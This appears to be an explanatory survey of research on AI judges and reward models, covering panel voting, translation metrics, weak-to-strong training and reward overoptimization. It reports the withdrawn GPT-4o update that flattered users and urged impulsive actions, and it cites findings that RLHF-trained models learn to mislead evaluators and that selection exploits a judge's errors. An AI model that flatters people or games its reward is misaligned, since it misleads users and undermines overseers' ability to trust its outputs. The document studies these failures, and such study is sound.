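The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94 per cent. On two similar datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best judge, because weaker judges with the same faults as each other outvoted the best one. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy recovered little of the loss.

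All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong, so unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time. That is better than a single judge's 70 per cent, so agreement is some evidence that a verdict is correct. But if the judges had erred independently, their unanimous verdicts would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Crowd annotators' labels count as the correct answers here, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the judges noticed something that most people missed. On items that every judge got wrong, over half of the mistakes were seeing a contradiction where people saw none, which could be a shared fault or a stricter reading of "contradiction". But Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where researchers had checked the preferred responses by hand, and the panel was worth 2.0 independent votes there.

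Panels looked better in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used no right answers. It tested whether judges contradict themselves when the order of two responses changes, or rank three responses in a circle. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, and people were inconsistent in about a third. Panels improved consistency by up to 15 per cent. This is compatible with Kohli's result, because voting cancels errors that differ from judge to judge but keeps the errors they share.

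The rule for combining the verdicts can help if the developer knows whether the judges mark too high or too low. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-4o marked law essays too high, and that judges tend to overrate answers from their own model family. Taking the lowest of three marks counteracts this, which an average would not do. It works only when judges mark too high, and Fan and colleagues needed marks from human experts to find out that it worked.

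Shared errors also undermine a common check on whether training has succeeded. If one judge supplies the training scores and a related judge evaluates the trained model, both may reward the same faults. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* calls this test circular when the two judges come from the same family. Kohli's correlations are averages across seven families, so choosing the second judge from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

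## Judges that are more accurate than their annotators

A trained judge can be more accurate than its annotators because random labelling mistakes average out. Testing whether this happens with real labels requires three verdicts on the same responses: the annotators', the judge's, and a more careful one to compare both with. Machine translation has the best data of this kind. Researchers there have spent decades building automatic judges of translations, called metrics, and have paid both crowd workers and professional translators to rate the same texts.

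### The 2020 translation ratings

Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition in which research teams and companies translate the same texts and people rate the results. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators reassess ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 competition. People produced three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest.

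Three professionals read each passage in context and marked at most five errors. A minor error usually added one point, and a major error, which could mislead the reader, added five. Scores ranged from zero, which is perfect, to 25, so a translation with one badly wrong word and two awkward phrases would get seven.

The competition's own raters for Chinese to English were 115 crowd workers, who scored translations from 0 to 100 by comparing them with a human translation, without using the Chinese original. Their ranking correlated negatively with the professionals'. One human translation that the professionals ranked second of ten sets came last of the nine that the crowd workers rated.

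The correlation is negative only because of that one translation. Among the eight machine systems alone, the published scores have a weak positive correlation of about 0.3. So the crowd had some idea which machine systems were better, but badly underrated a human translator.

The difference seems to come more from who did the rating than from the error-marking method. When Freitag and colleagues asked other professionals for a simple score from 0 to 6, their rankings mostly agreed with those from error marking. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked the human translation seventh. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) had found that professional translators agree with each other more than non-experts do and see a wider gap between human and machine translations.

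Freitag and colleagues then compared the metrics entered in the 2020 competition with the professionals. The table uses Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The raters' figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Agreement with the professionals' ranking | English–German, machines only | English–German, with human translations | Chinese–English, machines only | Chinese–English, with human translations |
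|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Metrics, on average | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

When only machine systems were ranked, the metrics agreed with the professionals better than the original raters did, and this was true of almost every metric individually. Each figure is a rough estimate because there were only seven or eight systems to rank. When human translations are included, the metrics lose their advantage for German, and for Chinese both the metrics and the original raters correlate only weakly with the professionals.

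### Which metrics had learned from human ratings

This result shows judges surpassing their labels only if the metrics had learned from labels, and many had not. Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, describe how each one works:

| How the metric scores a translation | Example | Human ratings used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Counts words or characters shared with a human reference translation | BLEU, chrF | None |
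| Compares meanings using a pretrained language model | YiSi-1 | None |
| Uses a translation model to test whether it paraphrases the reference | PRISM | None |
| Predicts a rating, using a pretrained language model | BLEURT | WMT ratings, 2015–2019 |
| Predicts a rating, using a pretrained language model | COMET | WMT ratings, 2017–2019 |
| Predicts error scores | COMET-MQM | Error marks similar to those the professionals made |

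The trained judges BLEURT and COMET learned from labels that researchers and crowd workers produced in earlier years of the competition. The professionals overturned the 2020 ratings made by the same sort of people.

The trained metrics' success against those raters is less impressive because a metric could beat the raters without learning anything from ratings. chrF, which only counts shared strings of characters, reached a correlation of 0.8 with the professionals on English to German. The five simplest metrics averaged 0.68 on that language pair, slightly above the average for all metrics, and 0.34 on Chinese to English, somewhat below the average for that pair.

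All these simple metrics used a professional's translation as an answer key and scored every passage by the same rule. The English–German raters, a mix of researchers and translators, supplied fewer than one usable rating for every two passages, and they rated different documents for different systems. A system's rank could therefore depend on which of its documents were rated and who rated them. Much of the metrics' advantage may come from avoiding this noise.

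A sharper test uses translations that the original raters and the professionals score differently for a systematic reason. One set of German translations came from linguists who had reworded an existing human translation as heavily as they could. The original raters ranked this set last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues attribute the low ranking to a preference for literal translations, which are easy to check.

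Metrics that count shared words also scored the translation far too low. Mathur and colleagues report that only the COMET metrics and one version of BLEURT, all of which were trained on human ratings or corrections, scored it about as highly as it deserved. The main COMET metric was trained on ratings by people much like those who put the translation last, so it seems to have judged this translation more accurately than its own annotators probably would have.

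Other translations in the same data support the opposite conclusion. Mathur and colleagues found that most of the metrics they checked placed the underrated Chinese–English human translation about where the crowd had. COMET-QE was trained on the same kind of ratings but takes only the source text and the translation as input. It scored two of the German human translations above every machine system, as the professionals did, but its ranking of the reworded one matched the original raters'.

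### Translation studies since 2021

Metrics have improved a lot since then. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) uses several competitions in which more than one group of people rated the same translations. It treats one group of professionals as the standard and scores the other people and the metrics by how well they match it. The table shows the scores, out of 100, for one human evaluator and one leading metric on each test set. The human evaluators are professionals who marked errors, except in 2024, when they used a simpler method.

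| Test set | Ranking systems: human | Ranking systems: metric | Ranking translations of one passage: human | Ranking translations of one passage: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, English–German | 96.5 | 85.5 | 58.9 | 51.7 |
| 2022, English–German | 92.6 | 94.9 | 61.1 | 57.6 |
| 2023, English–German | 93.5 | 92.1 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| 2024, English–Spanish | 80.1 | 79.8 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

Proietti and colleagues warn against concluding that metrics now judge as well as people. The measure used for translations of the same passage seems to favour evaluators that give finely graded scores, as metrics do, unlike people. A metric may also rank higher because it has learned the habits of the raters who set the standard. Researchers have reached exceptionally high agreement by optimising a metric to learn those habits. The tests may also be too easy, since a metric that measures only fluency matched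 the human evaluator at ranking systems on the 2024 set.

Leading trained metrics such as MetricX and xCOMET now learn from errors marked by professionals. Their agreement with professionals therefore measures how well they predict their labels, so it can't show that they are more accurate than those labels.

Not all the human evaluators in these competitions are careful, either. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025), 13 professional linguists reassessed English–Russian translations from 2024 without time pressure. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage and found an average of 4.66 errors, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors for the competition's annotators. A third group, who had excellent English but were not required to have translation training, followed almost the same instructions as the competition's annotators. They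 took 2.5 minutes and found 3.34 errors. Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing the right annotators may matter more than the annotation method.

With that much more careful standard, people still win at deciding which translation is better. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had three experts annotate two Russian translations of each of 300 English passages. They used two experts as the standard and measured how often others ranked the two translations correctly by their errors:

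| Evaluator | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Third expert | 75.3% |
| Annotators with strong English but no translation training | 65.0–68.0% |
| Best prompted judge, combining three language models | 69.3% |
| xCOMET-XXL, a trained metric | 58.3% |
| Competition annotators | 42.7% |

The trained metric scored almost 16 points higher than the competition's annotators and 17 points lower than the expert. The annotators' score is below 50 per cent, perhaps because they marked so few errors that many pairs came out tied. The prompted judge was better than the expert at a different task, finding errors. It found 60 per cent of the errors that the other experts had marked, compared with 47 per cent for the third expert, and a similar share of its marks were correct. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) provides evidence that even professionals improve their error marks on a second pass, so some of the mistakes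 attributed to a judge may be the expert's.

A metric that relies on a reference translation is also affected by faults in that reference. In *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), human references did not rank first in any of the three language pairs that professionals assessed in 2024. *REBEAL* also tested metrics on references with names replaced, for example by changing the painter Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso. xCOMET scored the same translation higher with the wrong reference in 27 per cent of cases, and MetricX did so in 23 per cent.

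### Knowledge from pretraining

Averaging ratings can't correct a mistake that most raters share, such as marking down free translations. But a judge built on a language model may need the labels mainly to identify its task. Its pretraining on ordinary text can then supply knowledge that the annotators lacked or didn't apply.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. A second copy of the larger model learned from correct answers, to show what it could achieve with good supervision. They measured success by the share of the gap recovered:

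share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term here is accuracy measured against the correct answers. The supervisor is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is a copy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

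On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. GPT-4 was therefore clearly more accurate than its supervisor, even though every correct label it saw came from that supervisor.

The result was much weaker for reward models, the case closest to trained AI judges. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and rarely more than 20. Even these figures measure agreement with human labels rather than quality, because the "correct answers" were human preferences between ChatGPT responses. A student that recovered the whole gap would have matched those preferences, including any bias in them, as well as the ceiling did.

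Students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. In the reward-model experiments, a student's accuracy could rise and then fall within a single pass through the data, as it began to fit the wrong labels. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions reduced this copying. On the language tasks, it raised the share of the performance gap recovered to nearly 80 per cent when the difference in size between student and supervisor was largest.

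A small model is not a very good stand-in for a human annotator, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. People's mistakes fill the text that language models learn from, so they may be easier for a larger model to predict and copy than GPT-2's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also note that pretraining text contains many examples of people doing the tested tasks well, which may make the right answers unusually easy to draw out. That is less of an objection for judges of everyday answers, because a language model has also been trained on many correct percentage calculations and could use them to reject the $96 answer about the coat even if many annotators had accepted it.

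Later work explains when the student improves. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur study a simplified case in which models predict numbers and error is the average squared difference. They prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − student's disagreement with the supervisor

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student's disagreement with the supervisor is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that the student can represent the truth, and that it can represent any average of two functions it can represent. Under these conditions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount of their disagreement. If the student can match every one of the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, the guaranteed gain is zero.

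The supervisor and student therefore need to make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, found that students gained more when their knowledge complemented the supervisor's. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so a student may gain less from data labeled by another AI system as models improve.

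Annotators can also leave out the cases they are likely to get wrong. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. A judge might therefore learn more from a smaller set of reliable labels on easy pairs than from doubtful labels on hard pairs, although the study used questions with known answers, not preferences.

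### Right answers inside models trained on wrong ones

A model that gives a wrong verdict may still have computed the right one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues examined this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) by training models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. When the prompt mentions Bob, these "quirky" models resemble the human simulator in the vault problem, because they give a person's mistaken answer.

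The team then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. They could train a probe on Alice's questions and test it on Bob's, to see whether its output matched the truth or the model's wrong answer. Probes separated true from false better in truthful contexts than in untruthful ones, and the best kind of probe recovered 89 per cent of that gap, or 75 per cent when the test questions were harder than the training questions. The right answer was easiest to read from the model's middle layers, before it had produced its output.

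So training on wrong labels doesn't necessarily erase correct information from a model, and a judge that picks the $96 answer may still represent $100 as right. But the quirky models had to retain the right answers so they could give them to Alice. A judge trained on a single set of flawed labels has no such second task, and over long training the information might fade or play no part in how the judge processes a response. A probe also improves only what a developer can learn from the judge, and leaves the judge's own scores wrong.

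### Agreement with experts above the experts' own

Researchers sometimes present a judge as better than individual experts because it agrees with them more often than they agree with each other. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report such a result for a prompted judge in *The Alien Space of Science*. They used an AI pipeline to turn research ideas into reports, and asked 50 people with advanced degrees and relevant expertise to compare the reports in pairs. Five people judged each of the ten pairs.

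The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, agreed with 68 per cent of the individual verdicts, while two experts agreed with each other 58 per cent of the time. The judge matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the judge's 68 per cent is wide, running from 54 to 80 per cent, which includes the experts' 58.

Even a precise result would not show that the judge was better at detecting quality. Suppose that a share s of experts prefers the first report in a pair. Two experts picked at random agree if both prefer the first or both prefer the second, while a judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with everyone in the majority:

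two experts agree: s² + (1 − s)²

majority judge agrees with an expert: s, if s is above one half

If 70 per cent of experts prefer the first report, two experts agree 58 per cent of the time, and the majority judge agrees with an expert 70 per cent of the time. Artiles and colleagues found almost the same figures. The majority judge agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other whenever they are divided unevenly, because it never picks the minority's choice and individual experts sometimes do.

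The same arithmetic holds when the majority is wrong. If three-quarters of annotators pick the $96 answer, two annotators chosen at random agree 62.5 per cent of the time. A judge that always picks $96 is wrong every time but agrees with annotators 75 per cent of the time. A judge that always picks the correct answer, $100, agrees with them only 25 per cent of the time, so it looks far worse than any annotator.

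Artiles and colleagues say their judge tracks the experts' consensus more closely than a typical individual expert does, which is a fair reading of the numbers. This is often useful, since the majority of five competent people is usually more reliable than one of them. But the agreement rates would look the same if the experts shared a preference for fluent, confident reports, so a developer needs other evidence about which report was better, such as whether its experiments replicate.

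## What happens when outputs are chosen by the judge

In most of the tests described so far, researchers picked the responses and the judge only scored them. In best-of-N sampling and in training, the judge's scores determine which responses are selected. A response can score highest because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so overrated responses are much more common among a judge's top picks than among responses overall.

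Suppose a model answers the coat question correctly in 98 per cent of its responses. The other 2 per cent give the wrong answer, $96, in a layout that the judge scores above everything else. In random pairs, one of these responses appears only about 4 per cent of the time, so the judge seems excellent. But a set of 100 responses has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one, and whenever it does, the judge picks a wrong answer.

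### How much of the winner's score is error

Errors spread evenly over all responses do less damage. Suppose the judge gives each response the score S = Q + E, where Q is the response's quality and E is the judge's error. Assume that Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If a response scores 3, we can work out how much of that to expect from quality. Q and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it, or 1.5. When one varies more than the other, they share the score in proportion to their variances:

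expected quality, given a score of s = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

The highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution averages 0.56 when N is 2 and 2.51 when N is 100. S has a variance of 2, so the highest score averages √2 times these figures.

| N | Winner's score | Part that is quality | Part that is error | Quality if the judge made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
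| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

When the judge chooses from two or more responses, error makes up half the winner's score, and the amount of error grows with the number of responses. This judge overrates only 2.3 per cent of all responses by two points or more, but it overrates the winner among 100 responses by that much about 38 per cent of the time.

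The same judge would pick the better of two random responses 75 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues derive a formula for how much of the winner's score comes from quality, given this accuracy. Quality's share is about a fifth when accuracy is 65 per cent and about nine-tenths when it is 90 per cent.

Even so, the winner's quality rises with every increase in N. Errors like these only make the judge's scores too high, while real judges' errors sometimes also cause further selection to lower the winner's quality.

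### Experiments with a "gold" judge

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so the team replaced people with a "gold" judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller judges on most of these labels, then used the smaller judges' scores for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. As selection became more intense, the smaller judges' scores kept rising, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell.

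To put different amounts of selection on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far the selected responses had moved from what the model originally produced. Their distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N. The gain in gold score, R, then followed two simple formulas:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

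The constants α and β depend on the judge. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gain grows at first, and β sets how quickly that growth slows. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. At 60,000 responses, d is only 3.16, but the gain would have dropped to 0.66. The team chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

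Larger judges and more labels led to higher gold scores and smaller falls. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 labelled pairs. The best gold score a small judge could reach grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. That square root rises by only 40 per cent over this 500-fold increase in pairs.

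Both studies measure "quality" by another model's scores, so they measure the gap between two judges. If the gold judge had learned from people to overrate confident answers, a small judge that overrated them in the same way would show no error. The fall in gold score therefore shows a trained judge failing even to predict the scores of the gold judge it learned from. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not cover a second gap, between the labels and what people really want.

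### Why more selection can make the result worse

Gao and colleagues note that independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall. They suspect that selection favors responses outside the range of the judge's training data. A feature that correlated with quality in that data, such as length, may stop doing so at more extreme values.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines how different kinds of judge error affect the quality of the winning response, assuming that quality has an upper limit. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner keeps improving as N grows. If huge errors are more common than in a normal distribution, a high enough score is almost no evidence of quality, because a huge error explains it just as well. With a large enough N, the winner is then no better than a response picked at random, and it can be worse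 if the judge's errors vary most on bad responses.

For questions with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose a judge's scores average 1 for right answers, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 for wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The judge scores the right answer higher in 72 per cent of pairs.

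| Number of right answers, and of wrong answers | Average score of the best right answer | Average score of the best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 3.51 | 3.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.24 | 4.54 |

When the judge chooses from only a few responses, it usually picks a right answer because right answers have a higher average score. As the number of responses grows, the wider spread of wrong answers' scores matters more, and the judge ends up picking mostly wrong answers.

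Accuracy on pairs is enough to tell whether having a judge choose between two responses beats taking a single one. It does exactly when the judge prefers right answers to wrong ones more than half the time. When the judge chooses among many responses, the outcome depends on its highest scores, which pairs seldom include. With 64 responses, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1 per cent of the judge's scores, yet a fault confined to that 1 per cent would barely change its accuracy on a benchmark.

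### Results with checked answers

Recent studies replace the gold judge with real checks of correctness, mostly in maths and code. Yano and colleagues used six reward models, including four from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, to score a collection with 10,000 responses to each problem. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, as in the example. Accuracy usually rose much more slowly with N than it would have with a perfect judge, and in some cases it levelled off or fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that accuracy rose and then fell on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

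The fall is far from universal, though. Gui and colleagues had four reward models choose among up to 256 answers to GSM8K and harder maths problems. When the judges received the question along with the answer, accuracy never fell by more than chance could explain. The team also tested 13 reward models on the five kinds of problem with checkable answers in PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, using 32 responses to each prompt. The eighth of responses that a judge scored highest had a lower share of right answers than the full set in only six of the 65 combinations of model and problem type.

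All six were in code. Eurus-RM-7B did best when choosing between two programs, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B lowered accuracy from the start, and with 32 programs each was about 17 points less accurate than picking at random.

InternLM2-7B had already done worse than guessing on PPE's code pairs, so its failure was predictable. Across all 65 combinations, ordinary accuracy at ranking checked answers identified the risky ones almost as well as a measure based only on the top scores. Developers who can check answers can therefore catch most of the problems with a simple test. The result is less reassuring about intense selection, since 32 responses will rarely expose a fault in the top 1 per cent of scores.

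### Similar judges, different trained models

A developer who picks a judge by its label accuracy assumes that a more accurate judge will produce a better model. Wen and colleagues tested this with their ten reward models, trained on labels with different shares of random errors. Each model served in turn as the gold judge, with the other nine as trained judges. They used every judge to pick the best of 1,280 responses and, separately, to train a Llama 3 model by reinforcement learning. They compared the gain in gold score from each trained judge with the gain from using the gold judge directly.

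More accurate judges generally did better. The rank correlation between accuracy and this relative gain was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But judges with similar accuracy could give quite different results. When one judge served as the gold judge, the gold score hardly fell no matter how intensely the other judges selected outputs. When a different judge served as gold, the score fell under selection by nearly all the others.

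The kind of pair used to measure accuracy also mattered. The most informative pairs compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-N, and top responses with middling ones for reinforcement learning, which changed the model more. A developer whose test pairs mostly contain one obviously bad response may learn little about how a judge will behave late in training.

Those results again depend on a model's assessment of quality, whereas Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained models. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers used each reward model's scores to build a set of preference pairs, with the top-scoring response as the chosen one. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set using direct preference optimisation, which makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Chatbot Arena users cast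 12,190 votes on the resulting models' responses.

| Judge used in training | Judge's average accuracy on PPE's checked answers | Trained model's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
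| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine judges produced models that scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. The larger InternLM2 judge was more accurate on checked answers than the smaller one, yet the model it produced scored 31 points lower, a difference too large to be due to chance. Among these judges, accuracy on the older benchmark RewardBench was negatively correlated with the scores of the resulting models. Developers who picked a judge from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard would have done worse than by picking one at random.

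A judge's agreement with human votes predicted the Arena scores best, ahead of its accuracy on checked answers. This is unsurprising, because the Arena scores also come from human votes. When the team adjusted the scores for style, agreement with votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on checked answers predicted them as well as before. A judge's results in its weakest category predicted the scores better than its average did, perhaps because training exploits the judge's weaknesses. These comparisons are rough, because the experiment used only nine judges, one starting model and one training method. It measured whether training with a judge produces a model that people like, not whether that model's answers are better.

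### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had become noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trained the GPT‑4o update by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this addition and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

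OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals came from the same source as the new reward. If users approve of flattery, training on their approval will encourage it, and the result will look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval.

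*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training models on human approval raised even careful evaluators' error rates.

OpenAI published no figures separating the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also didn't say whether the ratings reached the model through a trained judge or more directly.

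## Attempts to train judges toward quality

Developers have tried to make judges track quality by changing the labels, the responses, the weight of each training pair, or what the judge is rewarded for. RM-Bench's Normal split, in which the right and wrong answers share a style, helps compare the results. A method that improves a judge's ability to detect mistakes should raise its Normal score. A method that only reduces the influence of style on its judgments should raise the Hard score, lower the Easy score and leave the Normal score about the same.

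### Better labels

If better labels alone produced a better judge, bad labels must have caused at least some of the old judge's mistakes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues kept the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and focused on the data. They gathered 40 million response pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained on 26 million of them.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. A language model first described each task and what a good response to it would need. Annotators then had to check facts with a search engine and get a language model to run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final judgment themselves.

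In each round, the team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled and tested it on pairs that people had labelled. For every pair it got wrong, they pulled up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For every pair it got right, they pulled fewer as its confidence rose, so a correct prediction with 75 per cent probability led to two new pairs. Several language models labelled the new pairs together, after reading similar examples that people had labelled.

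The second stage involved no people. A pair stayed in if the reward model agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, the language models decided. A further check used a reward model trained only on human-verified labels. Neither check can catch a mistake that the reward models share with the original label, such as a preference for a long wrong answer.

The table compares two of the new judges with two older ones on PPE's votes and checked answers, JudgeBench's harder pairs, and RM-Bench.

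| Judge | PPE votes | PPE correctness | JudgeBench | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The first and last judges both start from Llama 3.1 8B. The newer one scores 21 points higher on the Normal split, so its improvement comes from more than ignoring style, and its accuracy on checked answers rose more than its agreement with votes. Model size therefore didn't cause the older judge's mistakes. But training on 26 million pairs may also have given the newer judge facts and skills that Llama lacked. Its 77.3 per cent agreement with votes is surprisingly high, since several strong prompted judges combined reached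 only 68.6, and some of the gain may come from similarities between the public training pairs and the benchmarks.

Better labels helped less on tasks where a judge has to work out the answer. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the new Llama judge scored 76.6 per cent, beating OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, which scored 67.5. On the coding problems, the Llama judge scored 78.6 and o3-mini scored 100.

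Liu and colleagues also tested the effects of data quality and quantity separately, using an early version of their dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their starting model. A judge trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open judge, which had 70 billion parameters. Results also improved when they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the discarded pairs and returned those pairs to the training data, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. An experimental judge trained with 14 million such reversed pairs scored 93.5 on the Hard split.

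The most useful experiment on label quality gave the same annotators three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average to 71.4. When they also saw the language model's description of the task, it was 72.1, and when they had search engines and other tools, it was 74.2. The three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may be noise. The annotators' labels therefore hardly improved the judge until they had help checking the answers. Filtering by language models alone, without human examples, added 0.1.

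### Edited pairs

Good content and polished style tend to occur together in ordinary responses, so a judge trained on correct labels can often learn to reward either one. Pairs can be edited so that the response with better content has the less polished style. If training on such pairs worked, it would suggest that judges rely on surface features because their usual training data seldom penalises doing so.

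*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind called Crome. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, lists the qualities that matter for a request, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one of those qualities while changing as little else as possible. For the coat question, it might take a correct answer in numbered steps and change the reasoning to arrive at $96. Both versions have numbered steps, so the steps no longer help to predict that the correct one is labelled better.

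A second kind of pair teaches indifference. The team takes two responses and attaches them to an unrelated question, such as who painted the *Mona Lisa*. Neither response answers it, so the label is a tie, however long or neat one of them is. The loss for a tie is

Loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. A judge that gives marks for numbered steps regardless of the question pays for it here. Nobody has to list the surface features in advance, which is a real advantage over methods that correct for length alone.

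With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, judges that compare two responses directly averaged 81.2 per cent on RewardBench after ordinary training. They averaged 82.5 per cent with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, and 87.8 per cent with Crome. Crome also beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording from *reWordBench*, but most of the fragility remained. Its accuracy was about 20 per cent lower on reworded pairs than on the originals, compared with 22 per cent for RRM.

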